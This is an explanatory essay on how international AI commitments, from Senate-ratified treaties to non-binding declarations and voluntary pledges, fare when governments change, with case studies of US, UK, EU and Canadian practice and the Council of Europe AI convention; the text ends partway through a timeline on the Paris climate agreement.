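# Designing international AI commitments to survive changes of government

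## What a change of government can undo

An AI commitment is a public promise by a government or company to do, or not do, something specific about artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have promised one another to study the risks of advanced AI models, share methods for testing them, and keep nuclear weapons under human control. Only a few of these promises are legally binding, and nearly all of them cover years when someone else may hold office.

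Turnover is the replacement of one governing leader, party or coalition by another. A reversal may follow, in which the new government withdraws from its predecessor's commitment, repeals it or fails to carry it out. Because of turnover, the government that makes a promise about AI is often not the one that has to keep it, and the other governments know this while they negotiate.

The Commerce Department and the State Department called the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a group of government testing bodies, for 20 and 21 November 2024 in San Francisco. The hosts wanted to settle priorities for joint work, but the Biden administration had only two months left in office. Donald Trump had won the presidential election about two weeks earlier. In September, ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*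 had noted that he was promising to undo Joe Biden's main AI policy. According to *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024), the visiting government scientists were among those who could have used some clarity about what would come next.

It was unclear at the time how much would survive. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the Network might continue under Trump, and a writer in Just Security expected change to be more gradual than radical, since the new administration would inherit AI policies spread across hundreds of departments and agencies.

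A commitment's durability is how long it stays in force and officials keep acting on it. Durability differs from ambition, which is how much the commitment demands, and from compliance, which is how well a government obeys it in a given year. The 1992 UN climate convention was durable but not very ambitious, since the United States stayed in it for more than three decades but it sets no binding limits on any country's emissions. United Nations dues are an example of a durable commitment with poor compliance. The UN Charter requires every member to pay them, and the United States has never left the UN but is far behind on its payments, as the legal scholar Jean Galbraith pointed out in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

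### Who must agree to make a promise, and who to end it

American law gives a president several ways to make a commitment to another government. Across these methods, the number of people who must agree varies widely for entering a commitment but much less for leaving one.

A US president needs the Senate's approval to join a treaty under Article II of the Constitution, but in practice can withdraw from it alone. The president negotiates the treaty, and two thirds of the senators present must approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate may attach conditions to its approval, and the president then ratifies the treaty. The Constitution sets out no procedure for withdrawal. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, traces how practice filled the gap. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, presidents and Congress shared the power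 through the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth presidents began withdrawing from treaties on their own. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, concluded that only the president has the power to withdraw, and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before an exit from the Open Skies Treaty. Some scholars think the opinion goes too far.

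A congressional-executive agreement binds the United States under international law as firmly as a Senate-approved treaty does, but it needs only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, given either before the president negotiates or afterwards. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was one. Congress can write terms of exit into the authorizing statute. For example, the 1948 law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization requires a year's notice. The first Trump administration announced its withdrawal in 2020, but Trump's term ended before the year was up, and Biden cancelled the notice on taking office. Where the statute sets no such terms, it is less clear whether the president can withdraw alone. The Office of Legal Counsel held in 2018 that Trump could leave NAFTA without asking Congress. Other lawyers disagreed, and Mulligan notes that no court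 ever ruled on the question because a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA.

A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Hardly anyone disputes that the president can make and end such an agreement alone. Most executive agreements are not of this kind. A draft restatement of US foreign relations law, which its drafters presented on The ALI Adviser in 2026, cites a State Department count of 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. It also cites an older study of the years 1946 to 1972, in which 88.3 percent of international agreements rested at least partly on a statute and only 5.5 percent on the president's authority alone.

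A political commitment is an agreement between governments that is not legally binding, such as a summit declaration or a statement of intent. Most of the promises governments have made to each other about AI take this form. A US president who can make such a commitment without Congress can also legally drop it without Congress's approval. The consequences of dropping it are moral and political. Since 2023, the Secretary of State has had to report some of these commitments to Congress.

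Promises made abroad usually need something at home to carry them out, and the domestic instruments follow a different pattern.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one with a signature, and the next president can cancel it the same way. A sole executive agreement is also as easy to end as to make. Passing a statute takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto, and Senate rules in practice require 60 votes for most bills. Repealing a statute takes the same votes, so it is the only one of these instruments that is reliably hard to undo.

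Funding, by contrast, usually lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress permits a programme and its spending level in one law, the authorization, and supplies the money in another, the appropriation, typically for a year at a time. The programme's supporters therefore have to secure a new appropriation each year, and its opponents can cut off the money if Congress fails to pass just one.

The voluntary pledge is the weakest form of commitment. It is a non-binding promise by companies, often made at a government's request. Legislators don't vote on it, and the managers who made it can abandon it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI firms signed one with Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the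 terms as telling the firms to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

### Ratification in other systems

In the United Kingdom, ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it. A government with a majority rarely loses such votes. Parliament has to legislate only where a treaty changes domestic law, and the same principle can limit ministers' power to leave a treaty. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would take away rights that people held in domestic law. Parliament passed the Act within two months.

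Canada requires even less. The cabinet ratifies treaties, and under a 2008 policy, which is not a law, ministers first put them before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, in 2002. Stephen Harper's Conservatives won a majority in May 2011 and gave notice of withdrawal that December. A Federal Court challenge to the withdrawal failed the following year.

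In Britain and Canada, whoever wins a majority can usually make agreements and leave them. Neither country has an equivalent of the 34 senators who can block a treaty in the United States. A foreign partner therefore learns little from ratification about whether an agreement will last, and would probably learn more by asking the opposition what it thinks.

The European Union is slow to enter and leave international agreements. The Commission negotiates on a mandate from the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The Council then concludes the agreement, usually by a qualified majority (55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population). For many subjects the European Parliament must also consent, and if an agreement covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them must ratify it by its own procedure. Leaving an agreement involves the same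 institutions. In July 2023 the Commission proposed that the Union leave the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement, and the Council decided to do so in May 2024, after Parliament consented. No single election replaces the Council, because its members' governments change at different times, so EU commitments are hard to reverse suddenly as well as hard to obtain.

### Formal exit, repeal at home and silent neglect

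Formal exit is the visible way to reverse a commitment. A government invokes the withdrawal clause, which says how a party may leave and how much notice it must give, and its partners learn when the commitment ends. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). None of the 66 was set up to deal with AI. The most prominent is the climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992 and which requires a year's notice. Galbraith argued in Verfassungsblog that a later president could rejoin the convention by relying on the Senate's original resolution of consent, though nobody has tried this.

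When a government repeals the domestic law or order that gave effect to an international promise, the promise itself still stands. The American Society of International Law's primer *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that Congress may override an earlier treaty in domestic law, but that the United States then breaches its duty to its partners. American courts therefore try hard to read the statute and the treaty as compatible. Partners to a political commitment lack this protection, because they cannot claim a legal breach if the domestic order behind it is revoked.

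In silent neglect, a government announces nothing but leaves posts empty and money unspent, and its delegations miss meetings. The nearest example is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the AI Safety Institute under Biden and was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of its parent agency has been filling in. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

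It is arguable whether that amounts to a reversal, and partners cannot easily tell neglect from a bad year. The center still does some work. In October, Scale AI released a 600-question test of how AI models handle dangerous chemistry, the first product of a partnership with the center that began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Secrecy makes the judgement harder. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

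The categories can also overlap. Under the January 2026 memorandum, "withdrawal" from a UN entity means only that the United States stops taking part or paying, as far as the law allows, which is the same as neglect except that it has a definite date.

### What stood in January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. It takes up one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoking order's opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy,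 but does not mention AI.

Revoking the order did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under it. Trump told two White House councils to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate, and gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Foreign partners therefore learned on the first day that the order had been revoked, but had to wait to learn what would happen to the policies that depended on it. The forecast of evolutionary change in Just Security was wrong about the order but closer to right about those policies. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, found ten months later that the safety institutes' work had continued but had narrowed to cybersecurity and to keeping AI systems within their makers' intentions.

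Biden's agreement with Xi Jinping that AI should not control nuclear weapons has also survived, but it is a different kind of commitment. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), called it the most significant advance in otherwise modest talks. It requires little of either side, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether either side is keeping it.

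| US commitment | Form | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI (October 2024) | Presidential memorandum | Trump ordered a review of all Biden-era memoranda on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Commerce Department decision | Survives under a new name, without a permanent head |
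| Membership of the Network (November 2024) | Political commitment | The Network has had a new name, without the word "safety", since December 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (September 2024) | Signed treaty | The United States has not ratified it |
| Biden–Xi agreement on AI and nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Political commitment | Werbach still saw common ground here in November 2025 |
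| Diffusion Rule on AI chip exports (January 2025) | Agency regulation | The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025 |
| AI companies' safety promises to Biden (2023) | Voluntary pledge | Six firms signed a new accord with Trump in September 2026 |

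## The case for ratified treaties

The United States signed a binding treaty on AI in September 2024 but has not ratified it. For people who favour treaties, ratification is the step that counts, and their case begins with how difficult it is. A minister can sign a treaty in an afternoon, but a president has to work for months to get it ratified and faces a real risk of public defeat.

### Why a president might choose the harder route

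American presidents can usually choose the form of an international agreement. *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* (Setear, 2002) found nothing in the Constitution, statutes or court rulings that dictates the choice. Presidents often ask legislators for approval even though this exposes an agreement to delay, rewriting and defeat. Setear argued that they take those risks to convince other governments that the United States will keep its promise. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin, 2003) made the same argument about Article II treaties and called them a costly signal.

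A foreign government cannot see whether a president means to keep an agreement, and a president who is bluffing can promise as firmly as one who is sincere. Getting a treaty through the Senate, however, takes effort. A president who intends to keep the agreement can expect its benefits for years, which may justify that effort. One who plans to break it gains only what the partner gives up before noticing. If the effort is great enough to outweigh the second president's gain but not the first's, only the sincere president will seek ratification, and the partner can judge the president's intentions by whether he or she chooses a treaty.

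Whether asking for a treaty signals sincerity depends on the political burden of winning Senate approval. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agreement is worth 10 to a president who keeps it and 3 to one who breaks it. If the burden is 5, the sincere president comes out ahead by 5 and the bluffer loses 2, so only the sincere one asks for a treaty. If the burden were 2, both would ask and the partner would learn nothing, and if it were 12, neither would ask.

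No president would go to that much trouble for a minor agreement, so Martin predicted that treaties would be used for agreements with large benefits. She tested the prediction on US agreements from 1980 to 1999. Later data also support it, if agreements among many countries tend to be worth more. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, cites a finding by legal scholar Julian Nyarko that a fifth of multilateral agreements were treaties, a far larger share than among US agreements with any single country.

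Swaine nevertheless doubts that partners read the signal. When they commit themselves, they seldom know which route a president will take, and they are even less likely to know in a negotiation among dozens of states. In Swaine's account, the pressure to use treaties for arms control came from Washington, although scholars often cite arms control to show that foreign governments insist on them. The Senate forced Jimmy Carter to submit the SALT II agreement with the Soviet Union as a treaty. In 2002 the Bush administration first offered Russia parallel non-binding pledges on nuclear weapons. Russia wanted a binding agreement, but there is little sign that it cared about the Senate's involvement. US senators then demanded that the agreement be a treaty.

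Turnover raises a more serious difficulty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, took up a distinction that the political scientist James Fearon drew between sinking costs and tying hands. Sinking costs reveals the intentions of the president who does it, but even a partner that reads the signal correctly doesn't learn the next president's intentions. Tying hands means making it harder to back out later, which could also constrain a successor. Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, argued that Article II treaties are better for sinking costs and congressional-executive agreements are better for tying hands. Winning two thirds of the Senate takes more political capital at the start, but a statute is harder to end.

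### Sixty-seven votes and a duty in law

The screening argument applies more directly to the successor, because the Senate's vote shows whether the opposition supports the treaty. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the mid-1960s, so a treaty that splits the Senate along party lines will fail. If a treaty passes, a good part of the opposition has accepted it, and if the opposition then wins the presidency, some of its own senators will have voted for the treaty.

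This is close to the rule's original purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* traces the two-thirds requirement to the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Southern states believed a supermajority rule had already saved them from an unwise treaty and wanted to keep the rule.

However, a Senate vote measures support only on the day it is held, and senators retire. The Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, by 82 votes to 13 in 1949. In 2022 a Senate committee voted on a resolution by Senator Tim Kaine to protect American membership. Roll Call's *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most* (2022) reported that one motive, which senators seldom mentioned in public, was fear of what a future president might do. They did not trust the 1949 vote to restrain that president. But they were still defending NATO more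 than seventy years later, when none of the senators who voted in 1949 remained in the Senate. The Senate had also approved the climate convention, and Trump ordered withdrawal from it anyway.

Treaties also create a legal duty that, under international law, binds the state whoever governs it, so neither an election nor a new domestic law ends it. Supporters of treaties add that breaking one damages a country's reputation in other fields. A government that ignores its treaty on AI gives its partners a reason to doubt its treaties on trade and defence. A new government therefore has a reason to keep its predecessor's promise, which the signalling argument alone does not provide.

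The reputational cost of breaking a treaty depends on whom the country's partners blame. If they blame one president and expect the next to behave better, the country's reputation suffers little. A government that withdraws by giving the notice the treaty requires has not broken it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is a Council of Europe convention that aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law as governments and companies use the technology. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Negotiations took roughly two years, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) lists the participants as the 46 members, the EU and 11 other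 states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico.

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and to prevent its use to undermine democratic institutions. Each party must have a system for identifying, reducing and documenting risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". When an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest decisions based on the system's use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. An independent body in each country oversees compliance, and each party reports to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention does not create a court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other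 peaceful means they choose.

Article 3 determines who has to follow these rules. They apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from all other private actors, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway and the EU chose the first option, and the EU will apply the rules to companies through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the second.

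A party may amend its declaration at any time. A new government that wanted to regulate AI companies less strictly could therefore switch to "other appropriate measures" without leaving the convention or breaching it. It would still have to address the risks, but other parties would find it hard to show that it had done too little.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

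The convention permits only one kind of reservation, a formal statement that limits what a country accepts in a treaty. It lets a federal country adjust its duties to fit the division of powers between its central government and its states or provinces, as long as the central government applies the convention itself. American senators often use reservations to win over doubtful colleagues, and this convention would leave them little room to do so.

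Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It does so on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If the last required ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. By 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

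| Signatories | Who has signed | Who has ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Signed on 5 September 2024 | Ratified on 15 May 2026 |

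The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records Parliament's consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified the convention at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts as one of the five ratifications required, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the fifteen members in the table.

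### The American and British signatures

Trump has left the American signature on this convention in place, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that no state has withdrawn its signature. A president can disown a signature, as George W. Bush did in May 2002, when his administration told the UN that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court. But *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley, 2007) explains that a state normally becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it, and that signing creates only a narrow duty in the meantime. An administration that dislikes this convention can therefore leave the signature in place and do nothing further.

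Trump is unlikely to send the convention to the Senate. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US delegation led by Vice President JD Vance refused to back even a non-binding declaration, Worldcrunch reported. Biden also did not submit the convention in the four and a half months he had, though he sent the Senate a treaty on marine life in the high seas in December 2024.

Britain's delay is harder to blame on the legislature than America's, because the Labour government that signed the treaty has a majority in the Commons, which is usually enough to ratify. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords when the government would ratify, and the minister gave no date (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Three weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw "no significant obstacles",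 but he described an extensive programme of work and had not settled how far the rules would apply to private companies (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Clement-Jones asked again in June and still got no date.

The committee reported on 14 September that the country needed an AI bill. The government missed its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Two years after signing, the government has not ratified the treaty, although it needs no supermajority and professes no objection. The time it takes to bring domestic law into line may hold treaties back as much as the number of votes required does.

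### Can a treaty on AI get through the Senate?

The obvious objection to relying on treaties is that the United States now makes very few. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, counted only 19 that the Senate approved under Barack Obama, the fewest for any president since Gerald Ford. During Trump's first term, Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reported that the president had so far submitted just one, a historic low. Bromund (2019), in *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump*, replied that the Senate approved six in Trump's first two years, only one fewer than in Obama's last two. Both counts can be right, because most of the six had reached the Senate while Obama was president.

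As of August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* list, which has some gaps, showed only one treaty for the Congress that began in January 2025. That treaty, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases, reached the Senate before Trump took office.

Treaties awaiting Senate approval do not lapse when a Congress ends. They can sit in committee for years, sometimes decades, according to a Legis1 summary of Senate procedure. This helps durability in one way, because a treaty can outlast an unfriendly Senate. The Senate approved a tax convention with Chile in June 2023 after about eleven years. An agreement on how to test AI models would be badly out of date after a wait that long.

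Some treaties do pass. In 2022 the Senate voted 95 to 1 to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO, and 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which limits refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Democrats held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans supported Kigali. American chemical manufacturers campaigned for the amendment, but no industry is running a comparable campaign for a treaty on AI.

Defenders of treaties can answer that the difficulty of ratification is useful, since an agreement that cannot get 67 votes would probably not have survived an election anyway. This is partly right, but ratification works as a signal only if some presidents are willing to seek it. When approval is so difficult that even sincere presidents choose another route, as in the example with an approval cost of 12, partners can no longer infer anything about a president's intentions from the absence of a treaty.

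Opponents of international commitments have also noticed that treaties are hard to ratify. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would require Senate consent before the United States enters or re-enters any climate agreement. The bill has 23 Republican cosponsors and no Democrats. Swaine likewise observed that legislators sometimes demand a treaty in order to sink an agreement. Anyone who insists that AI commitments must be treaties can therefore expect some support from people who want no commitments.

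### Is the treaty too thin to matter?

A treaty that many governments can accept may require little of them. When this one opened for signature, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints about loopholes and a lack of enforcement. Governments have since described it in similar terms to reassure people. In June 2026 the British minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that it creates no new human rights obligations and leaves states broad discretion, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU, the first party to ratify, did so without planning to change its laws. The proposed decision on ratification, which EU Monitor reproduces, provides for the Union to carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

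The low standard matters less for durability than it first appears, because the duty is to adopt *or maintain* measures. A party whose law already meets the standard has nothing to do now, but a later government that repealed that law would have to replace it with something adequate or be in breach. The convention also allows the parties to add agreements on specific issues, so its supporters can treat it as a base to build on.

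The gaps in the convention's coverage are a harder objection to answer. Many of the AI promises governments have made to one another since 2023 concern the most advanced models and military uses. The convention leaves out defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly does not cover models still in development. Even if every signatory ratified it, the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons and the Network's joint work on testing for national security risks would be no more binding than they are now.

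## The case for executive agreements and non-binding commitments

Governments were able to make AI commitments on nuclear weapons and joint testing, which the Council of Europe convention leaves out, because they did not wait for a treaty. Some advocates of lighter instruments want Congress to approve binding agreements by ordinary majorities. Others want governments to make less formal commitments and start work sooner.

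### Two majorities instead of two thirds

*Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) proposed that majorities in both houses of Congress approve nearly every agreement that now goes to the Senate as an Article II treaty. The proposal covers only agreements that Congress votes on after the president negotiates them. Presidents make most congressional-executive agreements under authority Congress gave in advance, and Hathaway did not consider those an adequate substitute for treaties.

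Part of the argument is about democratic legitimacy. The treaty process excludes the House of Representatives, even though modern agreements often substantially affect domestic law, as would an AI agreement that put new duties on companies.

Hathaway also objected to the power that the treaty process gives small minorities. By her calculation, senators representing about 8 percent of the population could block a treaty. In January 2008, 48 treaties were waiting in the Senate, one of them since 1949. However, most bills need 60 Senate votes, so passing agreements as bills would lower the threshold by only seven votes, from 67, and would also require House approval. Hathaway conceded that the gap had narrowed but thought seven votes still mattered in a polarized Senate. In the Congress of 2005 and 2006, the 67th senator, counting from the most liberal, was about twice as conservative as the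 51st. A 60-vote threshold also keeps much of the screening that supporters of treaties value, because a party rarely holds 60 seats.

The premise most relevant to changes of government is that these agreements are more reliable than treaties. American courts will not enforce many treaties until Congress passes a separate law to implement them. When both houses approve an agreement, they pass a statute that can also change domestic law to match.

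The statute also matters when a president wants to leave an agreement. Hathaway called the law on exit unsettled and accepted that a president could end the international obligation by notifying the other parties, unless Congress had limited that power. But a president cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so the Act's domestic requirements remain in force. Hathaway thought Congress could also forbid withdrawal unless a new statute allowed it.

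### Bradley's doubts about exit

Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, replied that if a president can withdraw from Article II treaties unilaterally, there is no persuasive reason to treat congressional-executive agreements differently. Congress cannot make an international agreement without the president, so a president who ends one is not simply repealing a statute. Congress also seems to have expected presidents to withdraw from trade agreements on their own. The law implementing the trade agreement with South Korea, for example, lapses on the day the agreement ends. Congress would have had little need to provide for that in advance if withdrawal required its vote.

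This also weakens Hathaway's point about the surviving statute. Suppose Congress passed an Act approving an agreement under which several countries require AI developers to report dangerous test results. If the Act simply required developers to report, they would have to continue after a president left the agreement. But if it required reporting only while the agreement was in force, the president's withdrawal would end the reporting requirement too. Bradley added that a law carrying out an Article II treaty can also outlast the treaty. The protection therefore depends on how Congress writes the statute, and drafters can get it with either a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress.

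Other scholars would restrict the president more than Hathaway does. Yoo argued that a president who left such an agreement without Congress would in effect be repealing a statute. Leynov (2023) notes that this objection applies both to agreements Congress approved afterwards and to those it authorized beforehand. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argued in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) that a president may not exclude Congress from the decision to leave an agreement that Congress had a considerable part in making.

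Bradley and Hathaway are now both drafters of the restatement of foreign relations law. Its introductory note on The ALI Adviser says only that presidents "often assert the authority" to leave executive agreements, which is true whether or not they have that authority.

Congress has tried the kind of restriction Hathaway had in mind, but on a treaty. A defence law for 2024 bars the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an Act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that this conflicts with the Justice Department's 2020 opinion that only the president has the power to withdraw. Until a president defies such a law, partners cannot know whether it would hold.

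### Why officials choose promises that do not bind

Winning even an ordinary majority in both houses takes time, and most cooperation between governments is too routine to justify the effort. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway tried to find out how much of this cooperation now rests on political commitments. There was no central record, so they built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies. Many of these agreements look like treaties, with numbered articles and termination clauses. To get the agreements, they filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments.

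The number of non-binding agreements rose between 1989 and 2016, and by the end of that period they were beginning to outnumber the binding executive agreements that the State Department reported to Congress. Presidents also signed fewer binding executive agreements, from an average of 257 a year under Bill Clinton to 148 under Barack Obama.

The count is incomplete. Older records are harder to find, which would exaggerate the growth. The total is also probably far too low, because the Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that might qualify and had released only several hundred. But nearly all the officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies were relying more on such agreements, and most of the experts they surveyed abroad reported the same, which makes the trend easier to believe.

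Officials also described in interviews why non-binding agreements appeal to agencies. One at the Federal Trade Commission said the State Department reviews a draft by email, and its lawyers might ask for "shall" to become "intend to". An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding agreements because the agency would not be in breach if it lost its funding. Many foreign regulators cannot sign a binding agreement without going to their own cabinet or legislature. Agencies can also revise non-binding agreements quickly, for example by adding an annex for each new project, which would suit work on AI models that change every few months.

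Most of the agreements involve continuing cooperation. About 57 percent provide for regulators to coordinate and 53 percent for them to exchange information. If one side stops, the other can stop too and has lost little. Joint testing of AI models fits this pattern fairly well, but a country that agreed to hold back its own AI development first and wait for a rival to follow could lose a great deal. Officials told the three scholars that they generally preferred binding agreements when they worried that the other side might not perform.

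### Less for a successor to attack

Non-binding agreements may also survive turnover because they give a new government little reason to act. It can ignore an agreement it dislikes, and it can keep one it finds useful without defending it in Congress. As Theodore Roosevelt's secretary of war, William Howard Taft made an arrangement with Panama over who governed the cities at either end of the canal. He called it "revocable at will", but later administrations continued to observe it. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, a non-binding agreement between the Soviet and Western blocs, grew into the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which still exists.

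US participation in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did not survive the next change of president. Obama made the deal as a political commitment because Congress would not have approved it, and he carried out the American side by waiving sanctions under powers Congress had already given the president. Trump left the deal in 2018 and used the same powers to restore the sanctions. Majorities in both houses had voted against the deal, and Trump had campaigned against it. The deal's non-binding form made it easy to leave, but he left because it was unpopular with Republicans.

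Quiet agreements avoid that kind of attack, but they are also easy to overlook. Before 2023, agencies did not have to report non-binding agreements to Congress or even to the State Department. The new reporting law covers only significant ones and exempts those made by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A new government may therefore drop an agreement without knowing it exists, and few people outside the agency will object.

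### Four AI agreements after the 2024 elections

Britain and the United States both changed government within a year of agreeing to test AI models together. In April 2024 their technology and commerce ministers signed a memorandum under which the two countries' AI safety institutes would share methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. Labour won the British election that July and kept the arrangement, and the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of the year. In 2025 the British and Trump governments each dropped "safety" from their institute's name. That September they signed a wider technology deal, also non-binding, under which the two bodies would keep working together on measuring advanced models. The United States paused the wider deal in December in a trade dispute. The pause did not cancel the 2024 memorandum, but it showed that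 cooperation on testing could be used as leverage once it was part of a larger package.

Something similar happened to the Seoul statement of intent. Ten countries and the EU issued it at a summit in May 2024, promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to make their technical work compatible. It led to the Network, which has since been renamed, and Trump's government has remained a member.

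The Biden administration launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states later endorsed it. They promised to use military AI in line with international law, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration. Much of it resembles principles the Defense Department adopted in February 2020, during Trump's first term, so there was little in it for him to reject. But in February 2026 the United States declined to join a newer declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, after backing the previous summit's text in 2024. Other governments could reasonably conclude that the 2023 declaration still stands but that the United States has lost interest in building on it.

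Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election. The two governments announced it in separate accounts of the meeting and published no joint text, although Werbach describes it as a signed agreement. Trump has not renounced the understanding. A month after the meeting, Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law as a statement of American policy, so that principle would have remained in American law even if Trump had dropped the understanding.

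All four of these agreements outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which is some evidence that light commitments attract less hostility. But they also required very little of the United States, and no company or voter had much reason to demand their repeal. A non-binding promise to delay a powerful model would be a much harder test, but no government has made such a promise.

### Paris, twice in and twice out

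The Paris climate agreement is the clearest test of what happens when a light commitment becomes a partisan issue. The agreement is binding, but Obama's negotiators made sure its provision on cutting emissions said countries "should" meet their targets rather than "shall". This let Obama join without a vote in Congress, and his government planned to meet the American target through regulations under existing laws.

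| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama formally accepts the agreement |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
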